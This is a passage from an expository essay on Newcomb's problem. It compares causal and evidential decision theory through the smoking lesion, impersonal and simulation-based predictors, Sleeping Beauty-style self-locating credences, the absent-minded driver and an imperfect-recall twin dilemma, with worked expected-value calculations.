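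CDT agrees, since smoking cannot give her the lesion. EDT seems to recommend abstaining, because smokers are more likely to have it. In Sjölander's terms, this is ordinary confounding, in which a third factor affects both a treatment and its apparent result. The evidential comparison, E(U | A = 1) − E(U | A = 0), is between people who smoke and people who do not. The causal comparison, E(U(1)) − E(U(0)), is between a population made to smoke and the same population made to abstain. If smoking is harmless, the causal difference is only the pleasure of smoking.

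Followers of EDT usually answer with the tickle defence, which Ahmed endorses, according to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*. The lesion presumably causes smoking by causing a desire to smoke, and Susan can notice that desire (the "tickle") before she decides. Suppose that half of all people have the lesion, and that 90 per cent of those with it and 10 per cent of those without it feel the desire. Once Susan notices the desire, her probability of having the lesion is 0.9. If the lesion affects smoking only through the desire, her choice does not change this probability, so EDT also recommends smoking.

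Ellery Eells extended the defence to any common cause that works through beliefs and desires the agent is sufficiently aware of. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* objects that this makes EDT and CDT agree only where the rational act is dominant, and that some Newcomb-like problems have no dominant act. The objection does not affect the smoking lesion or the standard two-box problem, because each has a dominant act.

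Neal doubts that the tickle defence explains why people think Susan should smoke. He suspects that they reason causally and that followers of EDT came up with the defence afterwards. He also repeats Ahmed's remark that if Susan can feel the tickle, her case cannot show which theory is right, because she should smoke under both.

The same defence applies to Newcomb's problem if the Predictor bases its prediction on whatever causes people's first inclinations. An agent that notices its inclination already has the evidence its choice would have provided, so EDT recommends two-boxing. Ahmed suspects that Shafir and Tversky's participants understood the experiment's fictitious computer program this way.

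### A lesion that affects how people decide

Participants in Newcomb's problem all want money and all believe the same things about the set-up, so their beliefs and desires cannot explain why they choose differently. To match this, Neal changes the lesion problem so that everyone has an equal desire to smoke and knows that smoking correlates with cancer but does not cause it. People then differ only in how they decide. Those with the lesion tend to follow a rule such as CDT and smoke, while those without it tend to follow a rule such as EDT and abstain. Susan has no tickle that would reveal whether she has the lesion, because she would want to smoke either way. Her decision is therefore new evidence about the lesion, so EDT recommends abstaining, while CDT still recommends smoking.

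Ahmed considers it absurd that a lesion could work like this. In any realistic case, he argues, it would also promote smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation, whose decision rule makes no difference to whether they smoke. Neal answers with a story in which everyone has always believed in a correlation that isn't causal. Eells objects that the lesion could not affect which rule a rational person follows. This objection assumes that everyone involved has settled on the correct decision theory, but decades of disagreement about Newcomb's problem suggest that careful people can be wrong about it for a long time.

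Neal thinks that Susan should smoke in this version too. He asks readers to imagine noticing that people who make what the reader considers good decisions get cancer more often than people who make bad ones. Few would try to avoid cancer by deciding badly. This comparison will not persuade followers of EDT, because they do not consider abstaining a bad decision. The near-universal agreement about the original problem is not evidence for CDT here either, because EDT with the tickle defence leads to the same choice as CDT in that problem.

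In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger and colleagues start from a common cause and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a rational person's beliefs, desires and decisions cohere over time, so the psychology that the Predictor examines also leads to the final choice. They compare the choice to a golfer's follow-through, which comes after the ball has left the club. A golfer who means to stop the swing at that point will still hit the ball badly. They therefore deny that a one-boxer who won the million would have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. For her to take both, her earlier psychology would have had to differ, and the Predictor would probably have noticed. They accept two-boxing for a friend who replaces a contestant at the last minute, since the Predictor never examined the friend.

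EDT agrees about the friend, provided that the friend's choice isn't evidence about the contestant's. The golfing comparison is less convincing. A golfer decides whether to follow through before hitting the ball, and that decision affects the earlier part of the swing. CDT also recommends committing to one-boxing if the agent can do so early enough to influence the forecast. But Neal's participants can still change their minds after someone has filled the boxes. By then only a common cause links their choice to the box's contents, just as only a common cause links smoking to cancer in Susan's case. Anyone who one-boxes because of that link has to explain why it is rational for Susan to smoke when the lesion affects how she decides.

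Viger and colleagues also imagine a game in which lifting the lid of the $1,000 box usually opens a trap door through which the million disappears. They suspect that few two-boxers would touch the lid, and regard Newcomb's problem as closer to this game than two-boxers admit. But unlike in Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice causes the loss, so under CDT the agent should also leave the $1,000 alone.

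### The same forecast for everyone

If the Predictor forecasts each agent's choice individually, agents may feel that their own choice controls what is in the box. Neal removes the individual forecast in what he calls an impersonal Newcomb problem. The Predictor estimates the share *q* of the whole population that would one-box, using staged trials as before. It then puts the million in everyone's opaque box if *q* is above 0.5 and in nobody's if *q* is below 0.5. Participants learn that *q* is either R or 1 − R, but not which.

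Let R be 0.8. The agent starts with even odds between a population in which 80 per cent one-box and one in which 20 per cent do. If it considers itself typical, its own probability of one-boxing is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. When it one-boxes, Bayes' rule gives the probability that most people do the same, and so that the million is in the box:

P(*q* = 0.8 | one-boxing) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

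The general result is 0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)), which simplifies to R. By the same calculation, an agent that two-boxes should be 80 per cent confident that the box is empty. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. These values are the same as in the standard problem with the same R, even though this Predictor is always right about one kind of chooser and always wrong about the other. CDT still recommends two-boxing. The actual payoffs are as follows.

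| | One-boxers receive | Two-boxers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Most people one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Most people two-box | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxers here leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers from the same population. The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, in which one-boxers often ask why two-boxers are not rich if they are so clever, therefore fails. One-boxers still expect to be rich and two-boxers expect to be poor, because each takes their own choice as a sign of what most people do.

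This separates two reasons for one-boxing that usually occur together. Past players' results give no reason to one-box in the impersonal problem, since two-boxers would do better in a record of any one population. A follower of EDT can still rely on the conditional probabilities, because 80 per cent of the one-boxers in the two possible populations combined would find the million. But only one of those populations exists, and the agent's choice does not determine which.

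Neal imagines that the population is the adults of Toronto. An agent who believes that it will probably choose as most Torontonians do can think of several possible causes. The climate may affect how people there think, long-established families may share genes, or many residents may have bought the same book. The agent cannot list them all, and CDT does not require it to, because two-boxing brings $1,000 more whichever cause is at work. If the agent discovered that something unique to itself dominated its choice, the correlation would disappear and EDT would also recommend two-boxing.

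The impersonal problem has only one category, so participants know their own category unless the Predictor keeps the population secret. Neal therefore recommends a population whose habits few people know anything about, which makes philosophy students a poor choice. He proposes Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the past week.

### Pollock's genetic test

The philosopher John Pollock, in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010), also uses the Predictor's method to argue for a form of causal decision theory. In a story that Neal recounts, the Predictor bases its prediction on a gene with a "one-box" variant and a "two-box" variant. It puts a million dollars in the opaque box for people with the one-box variant and leaves the box empty for the others. The agent can take a genetic test before choosing, which is free in one version and costs $500 in another. The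 test would reveal whether the million is in the box, but the agent should take both boxes either way. Pollock concludes that the agent should two-box without the test, and should not spend $500 on it.

The opportunity to take a test must be rare, arise by luck, and come after the prediction. If many participants could take the test, their choices would no longer follow the statistics the Predictor relies on.

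The result also depends on what the gene affects. Pollock first supposes that it influences only people's intuitions before they have solved the problem. Rational agents then take both boxes whichever variant they have, and if the variants are equally common they receive $501,000 on average. Neal points out that a rational agent's two-boxing is then no evidence that the opaque box is empty, so EDT also recommends taking both. EDT and CDT disagree only if the gene also affects what people choose after careful thought. Pollock says that such a choice would not really be voluntary. But if so, it would be involuntary whether or not a Predictor used the gene, and the difficulty would concern free will in general.

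Neal prefers a less tidy example, in which Norwegians and Italians settled a town and their descendants differ in what they eat, which church they attend, what they read and who their relatives are. The Predictor has a reliability of 0.8, perhaps from using church membership lists, library loans, restaurant orders or bowling scores. The agent has only a vague idea of how any of this relates to one-boxing. Neal argues that two-boxing would be best under every possible set of connections, so it is also best when the agent does not know which set is real. He suspects that people one-box partly because there are too many possibilities to picture, but nobody has tested this explanation with a Predictor of this kind.

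Both stories rely on the sure-thing principle, which Shafir and Tversky also cite. Under this principle, an option that is better in every possible state is also better when the state is unknown. Ahmed rejects this inference. In a passage that Neal quotes, he holds that agents before and after the test are "facing different problems". The agent's choice is a symptom of what is in the box only before the test, so an agent can consistently one-box in ignorance and two-box once it knows the contents. Assuming that only causal knowledge could justify this change would beg the question against EDT.

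Ahmed is right that EDT is consistent here. Its followers accept the sure-thing principle only when each state is equally probable whichever act the agent performs. Nozick considered and rejected this restriction on dominance. Pollock's argument therefore gives them no new reason to two-box, but the test does reveal an awkward consequence of their view. Neal says that, when the lesion affects how people decide, Susan would follow EDT by paying for a test and then smoking whatever the result, which he finds clearly irrational. The usual calculation gives a different result. Suppose that R is 0.8 in Pollock's case, that the two variants are equally common, and that deciding to take the test is no evidence about the gene.

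| Plan | EDT's expected value |
|---|---|
| One-box without the test | $800,000 |
| Take the free test, then two-box | $501,000 |
| Two-box without the test | $201,000 |

An agent that follows EDT would turn down the free test because it knows it would two-box after either result, and it would even pay up to $299,000 to avoid learning the result. Neal's verdict on Susan holds only if abstaining is not an option, since EDT ranks testing above two-boxing in ignorance. A follower of EDT can defend the refusal by pointing out that untested one-boxers win $800,000 on average. A follower of CDT will reply that the test cannot change what is in the box, so an agent with no other reason to dislike the result should not pay to avoid learning it.

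## Prediction by simulating the agent

A Predictor that relies on statistics infers the agent's choice from other people's choices, so nothing the agent does can affect what goes into the box. Suppose the Predictor instead simulates the agent and fills the box according to the simulation's choice. An agent that cannot rule out being the simulation then has to allow that its own choice may cause the box to be full. CDT can therefore recommend one-boxing, even though nothing acts backward in time.

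In 1979, David Lewis, who helped develop CDT, called simulation the "potentially predictive process par excellence". Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others wrote about simulating the agent without noticing that the agent might then not know whether it was the simulation.

### How the argument works

Neal had made the argument himself in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), two decades before his analysis of prediction by statistics. The paper describes a Predictor that measures a participant's brain and uses a powerful computer to work through what the participant will think. On a functionalist view of consciousness, having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, so the simulation is a second conscious being. It has the participant's memories and believes it is standing in front of two boxes, so the participant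 cannot tell whether they are the simulation. If they are, their choice determines whether the Predictor puts $1,000,000 or nothing in the real box; otherwise, one-boxing costs them only $1,000.

Scott Aaronson independently reached the same conclusion in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. He defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so a perfect simulation of a person is that person. He imagines someone whose mind wanders from the boxes to a summer camp, and who counts the letters in three of the names and phrases that come to mind, gets 27, and takes one box because the number is odd. A Predictor that foresees this choice must have followed the whole train of thought, and Aaronson infers that it must contain a copy of the person. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he describes the original and the copy as two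 entities "tethered together" by common interests, and calls this the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him.

The argument also applies to Nozick's story about the friend who can see into the opaque box and hopes the agent will take both. Neal points out that the friend may not be there, if the Predictor has simulated the agent but not the friend, and that a friend who understood the situation would recommend taking one box. The second point holds only if the friend is also unsure whether the scene is real, because a friend who knew she was looking into the real box would still hope the agent takes both.

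A two-boxer may object that this changes the problem, since the agent is supposed to know that someone has already filled the boxes. Neal accepts that his conditions could be read this way. He replies that Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect Predictor would then be impossible, because he thinks only simulation could make a Predictor so accurate. The argument requires only a Predictor that simulates people and an agent that knows this, so it does not depend on that claim.

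### What CDT and EDT calculate

Neal assumes that the real and simulated agents both want the real agent to get as much money as possible. For either agent, the real agent's winnings depend on what that agent chooses, what the other chooses, and whether that agent is real or simulated.

| | Agent is real, simulation one-boxed | Agent is real, simulation two-boxed | Agent is simulated, real agent one-boxes | Agent is simulated, real agent two-boxes |
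|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Advantage of one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing is $1,000 better if the agent is real, whatever the simulation did. One-boxing is $1,000,000 better if the agent is the simulation, whatever the real agent goes on to do. Neither act dominates, so CDT's recommendation depends on how probable the agent thinks it is that it is the simulation. This is a self-locating belief, a belief about which of several agents with the same experiences one is. If *s* is the agent's credence that it is the simulation, CDT's advantage for one-boxing is

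*s* × M − (1 − *s*) × K.

At even credence this is $500,000 − $500 = $499,500, the figure that both Neal and Cooper and colleagues give. Setting the expression to zero gives the break-even credence:

*s* = K/(M + K) = 1,000/1,001,000 = 1/1,001.

CDT therefore recommends one-boxing to anyone whose credence that they are the simulation is above about 0.1 per cent. If M were only ten times K, the threshold would be 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

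With the standard payoffs, even a slight suspicion that the Predictor uses simulations can be enough to favour one-boxing. Suppose the agent gives this only 1 per cent credence and, if it were true, would consider itself equally likely to be real or simulated. Then *s* is 0.005, and the expected payoff from one-boxing is $4,005 higher than from two-boxing. Rival rules for self-locating belief give somewhat different values of *s*, but one-boxing still comes out ahead. Neal also mentions that the whole scene might be a simulation, with no real agent and no real money. That possibility does not favour either act, because neither would then earn anybody anything.

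Under EDT, the agent's choice is also evidence about what the other agent chooses. If the two choices match with probability R and the agent has even credence about which one it is, the expected values are

one-boxing: R × M + (1 − R) × (M + K)/2

two-boxing: R × K + (1 − R) × (M + K)/2.

The first term covers the cases in which both agents make the same choice. The second covers the cases in which one agent one-boxes and the other two-boxes, so the real agent gets either $1,001,000 or nothing, with equal probability. The second term is the same for both acts, so the difference between the acts is R × (M − K), or $999,000 × R.

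When R is close to 1, EDT's figure is about twice CDT's. CDT counts only what this agent's choice causes, averaged over its being real and its being simulated. The other agent's choice makes a separate contribution of the same average size, and Neal points out that if both one-box instead of two-boxing, the total gain is 2 × $499,500. EDT gives the agent credit for the second contribution to the extent that its choice is a sign of the other's. Its own one-boxing raises the probability that the other one-boxes from 1 − R to R, so EDT's figure is

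$499,500 + (2R − 1) × $499,500 = $999,000 × R.

When R is 0.5, the agent's choice gives no evidence about the other agent's choice, and EDT and CDT agree exactly. EDT recommends one-boxing at any R above zero in the simulation case, whereas R had to exceed 0.5005 in the ordinary problem. The simulated agent's choice now determines whether the box is full, so one-boxing no longer needs a correlation to support it.

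Cooper and colleagues write that an agent that may be a simulation can influence either its physical act or the prediction, but not both. They contrast this with approaches like FDT, in which the agent treats its choice as determining both. Treating the choice this way is worth the full $999,000 if the simulation is perfect.

CDT's $499,500 advantage for one-boxing does not depend on R only because Neal's calculation assumes that the Predictor always acts on the simulation's choice, so its mistakes arise when the simulated and real agents choose differently. Neal also imagines a very accurate simulation followed by a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box wrongly. If the simulation is perfect and the assistant makes all the mistakes, a simulated agent that one-boxes raises the probability of a full box only from 1 − R to R. At even credence, CDT's advantage for one-boxing is then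 ((2R − 1)M − K)/2. This is $199,500 when R is 0.7 and zero when R is 0.5005, which is also EDT's threshold.

### Whether the simulation is conscious

If simulations had no experiences, an agent that was having experiences could conclude that it was real. Neal assumes functionalism, on which a detailed simulation of a person would have experiences. He thinks that someone who disagrees should treat the prediction like one based on statistics and therefore take both boxes.

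The zombie simulation would reason the same way, including "I am conscious, so I am real", and would also two-box, so the Predictor would leave the box empty. Since the zombie's reasoning is the same as the agent's, the agent's confidence that it is real has to rest on the experience itself. Functionalists and their opponents disagree about whether experience can support that conclusion.

A follower of CDT need not settle that dispute before choosing. Suppose the agent gives functionalism a credence of *c*, and would think itself equally likely to be real or simulated if functionalism were true. Then *s* is *c*/2, which exceeds 1/1,001 when *c* is above about 0.2 per cent. To keep two-boxing on these grounds, the agent would have to be at least 99.8 per cent sure that a detailed simulation of a person would not be conscious.

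The objection that one's present experience is that of real consciousness, and so cannot be a simulation's, has less force when the agent is a computer program. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) argues that, for an AI agent, running inside a simulation makes no important difference to how a computer carries out the program. The agent perceives its environment only through a stream of bits, which can in principle be identical in the real and simulated cases. Such an agent could know that simulations of it were running, understand how they worked, and still be unsure whether it was one of them.

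Neal agrees that a Predictor could easily copy a program and run it in the same artificial environment on a faster computer, but he does not assume that the right choice for an AI is also right for a human. He asks whether two identical runs would produce two conscious beings or only one. Anyone inclined to say two has to consider whether a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch errors would also produce two. If there were only one being, its choice would determine both whether the box is filled and what is taken, so one-boxing would have a causal advantage of $999,000 instead of $499,500, and CDT would still recommend it.

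### Whether it cares about the real agent's money

A simulated agent will never spend the million, and the Predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after the agent chooses. If an agent wouldn't care about the real agent's winnings were it the simulation, it can ignore the possibility that it is simulated and should choose as if it were certainly real. Neal accepts that in this case EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking two, as in the ordinary problem.

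He finds this indifference bizarre, because the simulation's thoughts are nearly identical to the real agent's and the simulation is never sure that it isn't the real agent. He even doubts that the indifference is coherent. He argues that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about their present self, and not about anyone who resembled it, would not care about their own future either.

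This last argument is the weakest part of Neal's case. A person can care about the future self that develops from their present state without caring about everyone who resembles them, and the real agent's later life does not develop from the simulation. Neal's conditions for Newcomb's problem also exclude any wish to affect what other participants receive, so he has to treat the real agent's winnings as in some sense the simulation's own.

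His 2006 paper suggests an easier solution. The agent may have intended all along to give the money to a worthy charity, which benefits equally whether the agent thinking about it is real or simulated. In the comments under his blog post, Aaronson makes the motive part of the set-up, saying that even a simulated agent aims to maximise the real one's expected earnings. Slight concern for the real agent is enough. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, one-boxing is better as long as it would, if simulated, value a dollar for the real agent at more than a tenth of a cent in its own pocket.

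A Predictor could still undermine this motive by simulating an agent that decides in the same way but wants something different. Suppose one agent would give its winnings to a hospital and the other to an orchestra, and each knows this but not which of them is real. If the agent that favors the hospital is the simulation, the million would go to the orchestra, which it does not care about. It cares only about the case in which it is real, so CDT recommends two-boxing. The other agent reasons the same way and also two-boxes, so the Predictor forecasts correctly and leaves the box empty. EDT still recommends one-boxing if the two choices are closely correlated, and so does FDT if both come from the same decision procedure.

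Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, describes a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself and does not care about its copies. Someone makes a perfect copy of it, and each of the two, in identical surroundings, must either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000. Being unsure which copy it is does not change what a follower of CDT does, because in neither position does its own choice cause it to receive the million. Both copies take the $1,000, although each would have received $1,000,000 if both had sent the money. Carlsmith finds this choice "totally crazy" and concludes that CDT is wrong.

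A causal theorist can accept Carlsmith's description and keep causal decision theory, because each copy gains $1,000 by taking the money, whatever the other copy does. But the case shows how much the simulation argument depends on what the agent wants. Anyone who thinks selfish agents should also one-box needs a different reason.

### Whether it can tell which one it is

Aaronson points out that people can't prove they are real by pinching themselves, because the simulation would do the same and be just as convinced. This holds only if the Predictor simulates the agent's surroundings as well as its brain. Neal notes that a choice might depend on whether an old memory surfaces, or on whether a pencil breaks during a calculation. The simulation therefore has to include the room and its contents, and the real room has to be isolated from the outside world. An agent that knew of any difference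 between the two rooms could work out which one it was in, and CDT would then recommend two-boxing to the real agent.

The same happens if the Predictor truthfully tells the real agent that it is real but tells the simulation nothing, and both agents know that it does this. The simulation can infer from the silence that it is simulated. If it follows CDT and cares about the real agent's money, it one-boxes and causes the Predictor to fill the box. The real agent, knowing that it is real, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. The Predictor is wrong about every agent that reasons this way because it simulated the agent in a different situation from the one the real agent faces. It could restore its accuracy by giving the simulation the same message, but the message would then be false for the simulation, and an agent that knew this could no longer rely on it.

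Two agents may choose alike even when each can tell which one it is. Carlsmith suggests a variant in which one copy gets a blue hat and the other a red one, and he thinks their choices would very plausibly still be strongly correlated. Cooper and colleagues distinguish exact copies, which have all the same observations as the agent, from copies that merely act as it does. Under ordinary CDT, an agent uses its observations to work out where it is, so the simulation argument works only for exact copies. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps treat anything that will act exactly as it does as an exact copy. This is hard to accept as an ordinary belief for an agent that can see that its hat is blue, or that has reliable evidence that it is real, because it would have to give positive credence to being something it knows it is not.

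### Three simulations and a majority vote

A Predictor whose simulations are imperfect might run several and forecast whatever most of them choose. Neal works out a case with three simulations in which the agents know the procedure and can randomise. The real agent and each simulated one independently take one box with the same probability *p*. At least two of the three simulations one-box with probability

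*q* = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³,

which is also the probability that the box is full. The real agent's expected winnings are

*u* = M*q* + K(1 − *p*).

The slope of *u* is 6M*p*(1 − *p*) − K, which is zero when *p*(1 − *p*) = K/(6M) = 1/6,000. The maximum is at *p* ≈ 0.99983, where the agent two-boxes about once in 6,000 and can expect $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than it would get by always one-boxing.

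Randomising helps because one dissenting simulation does not change the majority. If the real agent and each simulation two-box with a small probability *e*, the real agent gains an average of K*e* from the transparent box, but the opaque box is empty only if at least two simulations two-box, which happens with probability about 3*e*². With a single simulation, one decision to two-box is enough to empty the opaque box, so always one-boxing is best. The benefit of randomising grows as the two prizes become more similar. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, the best *p* would be about 0.983 and the gain over always one-boxing about $8.43.

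Neal then checks whether the agents themselves would want to randomise. Each of the four has a credence of 1/4 that it is real and 3/4 that it is one of the simulations. A simulated agent's choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has a probability of 2*p*(1 − *p*). The advantage of one-boxing is therefore

(3/4) × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × M − (1/4) × K.

This is zero at the same value of *p*, so an agent that expects the others to use 0.99983 has no reason to prefer either act over the one its randomising produces. The policy is also stable, because two-boxing would become the better act if all four agents were slightly more likely to one-box, and one-boxing would if they were slightly less likely.

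Neal takes this result to refute the idea that the real and simulated agents are one person who necessarily makes a single choice, which he thinks underlies some arguments for one-boxing. If all four had to act alike, the only possible results would be $1,000,000 and $1,000, and nobody could earn the extra eight cents. The example shows that copies can profit from acting differently, but it does not refute the view that they share a policy, since all four use the same *p* and differ only in their random outcomes. An FDT agent can treat its decision procedure as outputting "one-box with probability 0.99983" in all four places, and so reach the same optimum.

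The shared policy also matters for CDT, because the advantage of one-boxing is zero at a second value of *p*, about 0.00017, and negative below it. An agent that expects all its copies to two-box thinks its own choice almost certainly won't change the majority, so CDT recommends that it two-box too. If all four reason like this, the real agent leaves with $1,000, and none of them could do better by changing its choice alone. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, CDT permits the best ex ante policy, but it may also permit others, which leaves room for such outcomes. An agent that follows EDT and takes its own *p* as a sign of what its copies will use would instead choose 0.99983.

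## Treating an imperfect predictor as a simulation

If the Predictor always simulates the agent and acts on the result, an agent that follows CDT can one-box because it may be the simulation. But many Newcomb-like problems have a Predictor that is right only 75 or 90 per cent of the time, and don't specify its method. Cooper and colleagues ask whether the argument extends to these problems, so that an agent could always hold reasonable beliefs about being part of the Predictor's process that make CDT agree with the ex ante policy.

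### A Predictor that tosses a coin

If the Predictor's reliability is 0.75, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000, so one-boxing is the better policy ex ante. Cooper and colleagues model this Predictor as tossing a fair coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box with probability ½, whatever the agent is like. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. A one-boxer therefore finds the million with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾, and a two-boxer with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = ¼.

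The question of how confident the agent should be that it is the simulation has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in 2000. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and researchers toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after giving her a drug that erases her memory of the first waking. Each time she wakes, she has to say how confident she is that the coin landed heads.

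Halfers answer one half because Beauty knew she would wake at least once however the coin landed, so she learns nothing new by waking. Thirders answer one third because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of her wakings would follow heads. Similarly, the agent in front of the boxes chooses alone on heads, while on tails both the agent and the simulation choose. Halfers and thirders both divide their credence in tails equally between being the real agent and being the simulation.

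| | Real agent, heads | Real agent, tails | Simulation, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With these credences, CDT's advantage for one-boxing is $249,250 for a halfer and about $332,667 for a thirder, so both one-box.

The two rules can lead to different choices when the prizes are closer together. Suppose the opaque box can hold only $10,000, and the Predictor simulates the agent with probability *w* and otherwise fills the box at random. Its reliability is then (1 + *w*)/2. A halfer's credence in being the simulation is *w*/2, and a thirder's is *w*/(1 + *w*). CDT recommends one-boxing only if this credence is above 1/11. The table also gives figures for an EDT agent that expects its copy to choose as it does.

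| | One-boxes when R is above |
|---|---|
| Ex ante policy | 0.550 |
| CDT with thirding | 0.550 |
| CDT with halfing | 0.591 |
| EDT with halfing | 0.550 |
| EDT with thirding | 0.526 |

At a reliability of 0.57, a halfer that follows CDT takes both boxes and can expect $5,300, while a policy of one-boxing has an expected payoff of $5,700. An agent that follows EDT goes wrong if it is a thirder. It already credits its choice with what both copies do, and thirding gives extra weight to tails because there are two copies, so the agent counts the same benefit twice.

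A halfer's choice also depends on why the Predictor makes mistakes. In Neal's case of the careless assistant, the Predictor always simulates the agent, but the assistant sometimes acts against the result. There is always one real agent and one simulation, so halfers and thirders both assign a probability of one half to being the simulation. Under CDT, both therefore one-box at any reliability above 0.55. A thirder who follows CDT makes the same choice with either Predictor, but a halfer may choose differently.

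*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a bet that exploits halfers in a problem with this structure. Each time the agent has to choose, someone offers it a bet that pays $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A halfer values the bet at five cents and accepts, while a thirder declines. But on tails the halfer accepts twice and loses $2, so it loses 45 cents on average.

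Which rule performs well in the table depends on the decision theory used with it, so caution seems sensible before concluding that thirding is correct. Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, finds that when payoffs add up across wakings, a thirder that follows CDT maximises its expected total and a halfer sometimes doesn't. He does not think this necessarily settles the dispute, and Piccione and Rubinstein also take no firm view. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* disputes that guaranteed betting losses are a decisive objection to combining EDT with rules such as thirding.

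### When all the dependence runs through copies

Under generalised thirding, which applies to any number of copies, an agent's credence that it is in a given position is proportional to the expected number of times it occupies that position. In the coin-toss model, this number is one half for each of the three positions, so each credence is one third.

Piccione and Rubinstein proved the central result about this rule while studying people who forget what they have done. Suppose every choice that depends on the agent's policy is made by an exact copy of the agent or by the agent itself at another time. Then CDT with generalised thirding endorses every ex ante best policy, in the sense that an agent that expects to follow the policy everywhere else calculates that acting differently now would not cause a better outcome.

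Their best-known example is an absent-minded driver. He has to leave a motorway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he misses both he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. He cannot tell the two intersections apart or remember whether he has already passed one. If he continues with probability *p* at each, his expected payoff is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*². The maximum is 4/3, when *p* is 2/3.

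The driver may reconsider when he reaches an intersection. He always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so generalised thirding gives him a credence of 3/5 that he is at the first. Leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. A driver who passes the first intersection and then follows the plan can expect 2, so continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. Since the two values are equal, he has no reason to depart from the plan. A halfer would have a credence of 2/3 that he is at the first intersection. Continuing would then be worth 5/3 and leaving 4/3, so he would abandon the plan.

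The result also requires the driver to treat his choice at the other intersection as fixed. If he keeps the thirder's credences but assumes he will decide the same way there, the only plan he can stick to is to leave with probability 5/9, which is worth about 1.19. This is the same double counting that affects EDT with thirding. Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning intuitive and neither universally valid, although they call commitment to the ex ante plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

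The theorem holds because CDT and the ex ante calculation add up the same quantities. If an agent makes some act slightly more probable wherever it chooses, the effect on its ex ante expected payoff is approximately the sum, over all positions, of the act's causal effect in each position multiplied by the expected number of times the agent is there. Generalised thirding weights the same causal effects in the same proportions. Under the best policy no small change improves the ex ante payoff, so none is an improvement by CDT's calculation either. In the coin-toss model the expected number of choices is 1.5, and multiplying CDT's advantage of $332,667 by 1.5 gives $499,000, the difference between $750,000 and $251,000.

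A policy can pass this test without being the best. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows that the policies CDT endorses under generalised thirding are exactly the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points of the ex ante problem, where the expected payoff has no upward slope in any permitted direction. The highest point meets this condition, but so do lower peaks and even the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero. A computer can therefore search for an endorsed policy by following the slope uphill, but it may stop at a mediocre one.

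### The twin who wakes twice

Cooper and colleagues illustrate both the theorem and its limits with a prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora must each choose whether to cooperate, by refusing to testify against the other, or defect. Theodora decides twice, and a drug in between makes her forget the first occasion. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's payoffs are as follows:

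| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Defecting always gains Dorothea 2, but she gains 3 if Theodora cooperates. She can randomise, and she thinks that Theodora reasons much as she does but is more indecisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each waking with probability

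F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

This formula describes exactly what Theodora would do if, on each waking, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. She would run six simulations over two wakings. Counting Dorothea herself, there are seven positions, so generalised thirding gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 that she is one of the simulations.

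A simulation's choice matters only when the other two disagree, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). In that case its cooperation raises Theodora's chance of cooperating on that waking from 1/6 to 5/6. For this to benefit Dorothea, Theodora must also cooperate on her other waking, which has probability F(*p*). CDT's advantage for cooperating is therefore

(6/7) × 4*p*(1 − *p*)F(*p*) − (1/7) × 2.

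If Dorothea is certain that she will cooperate, or certain that she will defect, the first term is zero, because one simulation with a different output can't change the majority. CDT then recommends defecting, so it endorses always defecting but not always cooperating. It also endorses the two values of *p* at which the whole expression is zero. Dorothea's ex ante payoff is 2(1 − *p*) + 3F(*p*)², which gives these results.

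| Probability of cooperating | Ex ante payoff | Endorsed by CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

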